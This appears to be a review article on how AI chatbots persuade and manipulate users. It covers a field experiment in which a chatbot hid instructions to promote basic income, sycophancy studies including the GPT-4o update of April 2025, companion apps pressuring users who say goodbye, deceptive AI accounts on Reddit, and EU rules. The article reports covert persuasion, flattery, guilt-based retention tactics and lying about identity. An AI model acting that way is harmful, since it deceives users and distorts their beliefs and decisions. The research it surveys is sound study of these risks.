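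Under the secret instruction, when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences of argument. It was to do this at most once per conversation and "only when it fits organically". A second model checked whether each remark sounded natural, and before the user saw the reply, the software removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The resulting remarks were much like the one about the road charge in the household budget.

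The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but left the subjects up to them.

### The result

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
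| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

All the shifts are towards the side the chatbot argued for. The hidden effect is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for movement in the expected direction alone. That test is legitimate because Velez and colleagues registered it in advance, but the effect would narrowly miss significance on the more common two-sided test. The change of one percentage point could easily be zero.

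Even if the true effect were 0.069 SD, the upper end of the interval, it would be less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this kind of hidden persuasion was weak, though it leaves some doubt about whether it worked at all.

Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was significant. But this is a poor test of whether repeated nudges accumulate, because the average person in the hidden-persuasion group had only about two conversations that mentioned basic income.

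### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to see at least one, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested financial topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

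Rarity explains only part of the result. Among people who finished the study, the secret instruction raised the share who met an argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. (Some mentions of basic income didn't argue for that side.) If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If people who met a hidden argument had moved as far as people in the open conversation (0.36 SD), the average shift for the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found.

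Some of the remaining gap may be because the effect of hidden remarks faded. The final survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone might have read a hidden remark weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Recent remarks therefore seem to have had more influence, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways, since their own use of the chatbot put them in this group.

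The remarks were also short. Sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, a sentence or two in passing leaves out most of what persuades them. Arguments against basic income were weaker still, because the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. The hidden effect was 0.022 SD for supporters of the policy and 0.057 SD for opponents, although the open conversation moved supporters more than opponents.

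Most participants used DeepSeek V3.2, though they could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. Both models were persuasive in a separate test with 1,000 people, where one open conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

It is less clear whether more frequent remarks would have shifted opinions more. Using conversations from the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues predicted how often each person would give the chatbot an opening to persuade them. The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the top third's opinions didn't move further. With an average effect this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of repetition.

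### A slanted answer when the topic is set

The earlier side experiment on social media shows what happens when the topic does come up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media, which left little uncertainty about exposure. The slanted chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, and neither it nor the balanced version told users about its instructions.

The initial shift of 0.168 SD (95% interval 0.095 to 0.240) was five times the effect of the hidden remarks about basic income. The shift fell to 0.101 SD at three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

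The slanted version didn't mention harms unless the user did, and it steered web searches towards favourable studies. Much of the change was in people's beliefs about harm, including whether scientists agree that social media damages mental health. That belief was still about 0.1 SD weaker eight weeks after the experiment.

Velez and colleagues hadn't registered this test in advance and present it mainly as a check that their instructions could work, but it may be more important than that. A chatbot that hides its aim can evidently still persuade users who spend time on the subject, and people often turn to chatbots to learn about something. A one-sided answer to a direct question could therefore do more harm than a remark slipped into advice about something else.

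### How often people talk politics with chatbots

The harm from slanted answers depends on how often users raise the topic. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Only about 0.7% were about the midterm elections, even though the experiment ended just weeks before them.

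Figures for Claude are similar. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, while 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that users want information rather than recommendations, and that they ask for more of it near elections. The slant of ordinary factual answers is therefore more relevant than whether a chatbot will endorse a candidate.

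A small share of conversations can still involve a fair number of users. People in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. At the rates above, at most 3% of these people would have raised abortion and at most 20% would have raised immigration.

An open argument that moves people by 0.36 SD would shift average opinion as much as the hidden instruction did if it reached only about 9% of users. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers on a popular topic could plausibly reach that share. But its users might not accept an open attempt to persuade them, and a slanted answer would probably have an effect smaller than 0.36 SD.

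### What users noticed

Some people sensed that something was wrong. The hidden-persuasion group was more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). These differences are small, but each is more than three times the shift in opinion about basic income. The open conversation raised the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade much more, by 1.55 SD.

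Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion has a commercial cost, because users who notice it may leave. Their evidence is suggestive. People in the hidden-persuasion group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid them for each week of regular use, which gave them a reason to stay. Users of a commercial chatbot could switch to a competitor, although many might not bother over a mild suspicion.

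xAI's Grok provides an extreme contrast. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Grok didn't wait for a natural opening, so it could reach far more people than the restrained chatbot in the experiment, but the remarks were so out of place that they quickly became news. A company that wants more exposure for its views has to move some way towards Grok's behaviour, and each step makes the attempt easier to notice.

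Outsiders can also look for hidden persuasion without relying on users' suspicions. A chatbot's instructions can influence people only through what it writes, so an auditor who regularly asked it the same questions could see when its answers became more political. Brief remarks that appear in 3% of conversations and depend on what the user already thinks would be harder to detect, so an auditor would need many simulated users with different opinions.

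### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment probably made hidden persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few people had firm views on the topic. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot often and changed the platform to encourage economic subjects. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in a prominent election.

Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion harder. A company could train a model to be persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, instead of relying on a written instruction. It could also feed the chatbot biased sources, or slant answers on many subjects in the same political direction. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month and had been told in the consent form that they might see persuasive information. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for years may be less guarded.

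The participants weren't typical voters either. Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and 52% of those in the main experiment were Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states.

The tenfold difference between hidden and open persuasion may also shrink over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect when it was strongest, and some people may have given the answer they thought the chatbot or the researchers wanted. If the effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still four times the hidden effect. At the rate in their later study, only about 0.05 SD would remain after five to ten months.

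Nobody knows how long the hidden effect itself lasts. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

### Whether laboratory persuasion appears in the world

The experiment supports doubts that AI's success at persuasion in paid studies will carry over to politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. One campaign in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text with voters, and only 1.7% of those it contacted replied. Of these, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

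The campaign's effect depends heavily on how many people pay attention. If it contacted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply. If all of them were as open to persuasion as the participants in the open conversation, where support moved by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters. That is 0.36% of the people it contacted, far below 21%, though it could still decide a very close race.

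Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have done better than their polls if the advertisements had worked. But polls miss for many reasons, and a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed in a four-point error. The experiments also tested conversation, and we can learn little about that from advertisements.

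Foreign influence operations are a more relevant example, since their organisers have few scruples. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. But these operations date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models are more persuasive.

Simon attributes the gap to cost as well as attention. By one estimate, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even if the conversation itself is cheap.

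A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have that problem, because millions of people already use it every day. The field experiment is useful because it gave the persuader a similar audience of people who were used to the chatbot and talked to it every week. Even then, the topic came up too rarely and too briefly to have much influence.

Elections may also be too narrow a test of harm. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to affect election results much soon but may gradually erode trust in institutions. Velez and colleagues found no significant change in trust in the chatbot or attitudes to AI, but they didn't ask about institutions.

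The best counterexample to the sceptics is a covert experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Linch, who also doubts that AI matches professionals outside the laboratory, describes the experiment. Accounts run by GPT-4o changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of post, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile.

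The two figures measure different things, but Linch thinks laboratory studies may underestimate what AI can do, partly because ethical rules require it to be honest. The accounts on Reddit lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Neither the open nor the hidden chatbot in the field experiment had instructions to deceive people in that way. But people on r/ChangeMyView have already decided to read the other side's arguments, so the Zurich researchers already had the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

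## Flattery and emotional pressure from chatbots

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister or a plan to resign, every reply can influence what they do next. The chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the topic, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did with basic income. The main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, also pressure people who try to stop chatting.

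A chatbot's praise is usually obvious, but the bias behind it is hard to see. A user whose decision the chatbot calls brave can't tell whether it would have praised the opposite decision as warmly.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They counted how often a reply endorsed something the user had done or was considering, and left out replies that took no clear side. The models answered three sets of messages:

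- 3,027 requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more".
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed all these authors, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

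The paper's main finding is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, gave 50%. The 49% appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase.

The models do seem too agreeable, but the comparison with humans is harsh. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero by design, because the researchers picked only posters whom the forum had blamed. On the requests for advice, the humans were newspaper columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit comments, who risk nothing by disagreeing with a stranger. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel might be nearly as supportive as a chatbot.

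Leaving out the neutral replies also raises the rates. On the harmful statements, the typical model took a clear side in only about 1,430 of its 6,560 replies, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. Cheng and colleagues argue that a neutral reply can still amount to approval, for example by offering practical tips without questioning the plan.

### One conversation about a conflict

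Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

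| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is the most realistic case. Judging by the percentage changes in the paper, willingness to make amends in that experiment was about 4.9 after criticism and 4.4 after flattery. On average, flattered people were still more willing than unwilling to make amends.

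Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. Their judgement of the conflict did not depend on whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like, or on whether they believed a person or an AI system had written it. They did trust a reply more if they thought it came from a person.

All these are measures of opinions and intentions. An exploratory analysis came closer to measuring behaviour by examining letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. But participants wrote the letters for the researchers, nobody else received them, and the experiments didn't follow the relationships afterwards. Some participants may also have been right in the real conflicts.

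A larger problem is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism. They left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot for comparison. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right. Together, though, they suggest that much of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from the critical chatbot. If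 so, flattery does harm mainly by depriving users of an objection that might have changed their minds, and the harm depends on whether anyone else in their lives would have made that objection.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery reached a far larger audience when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

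As well as complimenting people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to VentureBeat (2025), users said it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several measures and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

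A few expert testers told OpenAI the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update could have reached that many people, but the figure doesn't show how many it affected. OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how many replies were sycophantic, how many people asked for personal advice during those days, or what anyone did as a result. The episode is good evidence that a flattering model can pass a company's checks and reach a huge audience, but it provides no measurement of harm.

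Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing them with users of the old one. It looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If it had also asked both groups about their decisions and relationships a few weeks later, the test would have been a field experiment on sycophancy.

### Severe cases in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The team focused on "disempowerment", which they defined as people holding false beliefs about their situation, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

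A transcript seldom shows what someone did next, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential from "none" to "severe" in each conversation that passed an initial screening. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user. Flattering agreement was the most common way conversations distorted beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare.

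Milder problems were much more common when people discussed their private lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use.

Some transcripts contained signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Several had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". These accounts are better evidence of harm than intentions stated in a survey because they describe things people had done, but they can't show what those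 people would have done without Claude. The true rates may be higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out.

The model's ratings are rough. In a validation test, more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The model could rate a case "severe" when a human rated it "moderate" and still meet that standard, so the rate of severe cases could be well off.

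The share of people affected is also unknown, because the study counted conversations rather than people. If severe distortion occurred at random, someone having five conversations a week would have about an 18% chance of encountering it at least once in a year. But the same few users probably account for many cases, which would make the share of people affected smaller and the harm to each of them greater.

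Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that people notice, which is a serious weakness in the kind of feedback OpenAI had added to its training.

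In these rated conversations, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Changes in the models may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with an app's chatbot and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps.

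On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve well-being, produced no such replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot and promising something interesting if the user stayed.

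GPT-4o wrote the conversations and the researchers supplied the goodbyes, though the paper's abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells". The 37.4% average also leaves out Flourish, and the rate across all 1,200 replies was 31%.

Users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in data from Cleverbot, Flourish and an earlier experiment. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often, a manipulative reply to a goodbye would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations, and someone who chatted every day would probably get one within a month. This is only a rough estimate of exposure.

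The audit can't show that companies intended these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so a jealous reply may simply come from a chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend. The contrast with Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then choose a goodbye message. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

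| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
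| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The mildest-sounding hook kept people longest and didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit. The openly controlling and needy replies also delayed people, but they harmed the company. The subtle tactic worked better than the blunt ones here, whereas hidden political persuasion was much weaker than open argument. One likely reason is that the hook reached everyone just as they were deciding whether to leave.

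Manipulative replies kept people talking mainly by making them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Some of the other replies made people angry, which led them to answer back. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. This fits the definition of manipulation well. A later summary by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that the curiosity effect was weaker in people who perceived an intent to manipulate them.

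The measured harm is small, however. The abstract reports an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", but engagement was close to zero to begin with, and even the best hook kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half. The researchers didn't test whether such replies make people use an app more often, spend more money or see less of their friends. A third experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chatting and after 15. Guilt played no measurable part here, but it might matter more to someone who had been talking to the chatbot for months, which none of the participants had. The people who reported an intention to stop using the app were also imagining an app they had never used.

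### Trials lasting several weeks

Four randomised trials followed chatbot users for longer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it warmer or colder, and British adults talked to one version every weekday. Ibrahim and colleagues had Americans discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked ChatGPT users' access to AI assistants. The smallest trial appears in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion apps.

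| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main effect | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Warm version raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 | Psychological and social health (no benefit from use) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattering or neutral chatbot | Flattery lowered satisfaction with social life by 0.20 SD | Time with others, humility, emotional well-being |
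| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD | Emotional state, wider well-being |
| Trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | None overall | Loneliness, relationships |

In Ibrahim's trial, people with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with other people than those with the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They think flattery makes friends seem less understanding by comparison, since people with the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. But the group without a chatbot didn't take the weekly satisfaction surveys, so the trial can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the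 neutral chatbot raised it.

The topics also made flattery more likely to matter than in ordinary use. Participants chose from prompts about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who had tried all three styles wanted to continue with the flattering one, so offering users a choice wouldn't remove the problem.

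People don't necessarily become fonder of a chatbot the longer they use it. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions scored 11 points out of 100 higher for engagement than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same month. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to continuing to want something while liking it less, which can be an early sign of dependence. The sadness was modest, and the pattern isn't evidence of addiction. In the trial with 183 people, word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

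The fall in loneliness in Zhao's trial is weak evidence about the effects of flattery, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Two weeks after the break, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower in the two-week group, but only 66% of the one-day group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group. People who have just given up AI for two weeks may also report less loneliness because they expect to feel more sociable.

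Chatbots can have good effects too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of Flourish among students, found improvements in some positive feelings and in sense of belonging, but no change in negative feelings. Flourish is the app that let users leave without pressure, but the trial doesn't show that this was why it helped.

Studies that don't control how much people chat often report more alarming results. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), earlier work found that heavier chatbot users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of companions predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they typically last only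 weeks, so they can't rule out harm that takes years to develop.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious claims concern individual users. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and De Freitas and colleagues refer to legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai. Lawsuits contain allegations, and even if a court accepted them, they wouldn't show how often chatbots cause such harm, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm or how many would have been in danger anyway.

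The trials can't establish that rate either. Ibrahim and colleagues had roughly 340 people in each of their four groups. If flattery caused a crisis in, say, one user in a thousand, a group of that size would have about a 70% chance of including no cases. Among 500 million users, the same rate would mean 500,000 crises.

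## What laws and AI companies treat as priorities

Regulators and AI companies have had to write rules without knowing how often chatbots cause serious harm. The strictest rules target manipulation, and they apply only when the harm meets a high threshold. Implied insults are mostly covered by softer rules, such as companies' guidelines for how their models should behave.

### The European ban on manipulation

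The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the European Union's main AI law, lists nine banned practices, starting with harmful manipulation and deception. The manipulation ban took effect in February 2025. According to EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026.

Amendments passed in 2026 left the manipulation ban in place and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the new ban at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The manipulation ban carries the same maximum.

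The ban is in Article 5(1)(a). Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, breaks it into four conditions, and a product is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

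A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Text rarely works this way, because the reader sees the words. Deceptive techniques and manipulative ones, such as playing on guilt, are more relevant to chatbots.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes the Commission's guidelines to mean that the ban applies only if the company supplying or using the system intends to cause significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody meant to manipulate. The second reading fits the law better, since Article 5(1)(a) covers effects as well as aims, and the Act's preamble states that intent to cause harm is unnecessary. The difference matters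 for language models because they can become manipulative through training without anyone intending it.

"Material distortion" means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision enough that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A change of opinion is therefore not enough unless it leads to such a decision.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, whether it is significant depends on the circumstances, including how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that the Commission thinks are unlikely to cause significant harm. One uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, so a subliminal technique can be legal if it benefits people.

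### Two invented products

Suppose an email program's writing assistant has a secret instruction to favour the town's road charge. The technique is arguably deceptive, especially if the company advertises the assistant as neutral. It probably isn't subliminal, because users can read every suggestion. In the autocomplete experiments, slanted assistants changed people's opinions and most users didn't notice, but a regulator would also have to show that the assistant changed a decision, such as a vote. Even then, a small daily charge for drivers is hardly significant harm. The assistant would almost certainly be legal under Article 5(1)(a), though a similar tool that steered people into ruinous pension investments probably would not be.

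The second product is a companion app whose chatbot tells users that it will suffer if they leave. This is emotional pressure, so the second condition looks easy to meet. Arthur Cox's list includes companions designed to keep people engaged, but only if they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices.

The other two conditions are harder to meet. Someone who stays after saying goodbye has arguably made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective reply kept people for less than two minutes. That delay is not significant harm by itself, so a regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as users losing sleep night after night or giving up their friends. A separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age, might better suit an app aimed at lonely teenagers, but it also requires significant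 harm.

The companion is therefore at more risk under the law than the writing assistant, although researchers have better evidence that slanted assistants change minds.

Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover the staff review that praises an older worker for learning software quickly, since the review isn't meant to change her behaviour. But the Act classes AI tools for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk, which gives companies extra duties instead of banning the tools. This is the part of the law most closely related to the research on dialect and biased advice.

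### AI edits and general-purpose models

Wachter and colleagues argue that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, directly addresses AI that influences opinion by drafting, editing or explaining posts. They are largely right about Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which bans manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, because a slightly slanted post rarely does.

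One rule that comes closer requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. The grace period for products already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky quotes an exemption for tools that assist with "standard editing" or don't substantially change the meaning of the user's text. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that some edits reversed a post's stance. A company whose tool did that could hardly claim that the meaning was unchanged, but it might still argue that the tool was doing standard editing. The mark wouldn't help readers much anyway, because it shows only that AI produced the text, not which way the text leans.

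The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that these became enforceable in August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. For the most powerful models, the code requires them to assess four "systemic risks":

- cyberattacks
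- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It focuses on large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, particularly when they can't reasonably detect the influence. This description fits a slanted writing assistant much better than Article 5(1)(a) does, but only if the slant comes from a powerful model and could have large-scale effects.

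### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it will do before releasing a model that has them. The first version covered persuasion. The second, from April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

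- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability behind it.
- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

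OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as records of where content came from. It would rely on its rules for model behaviour and on investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would also restrict the use of its models for political campaigns and lobbying.

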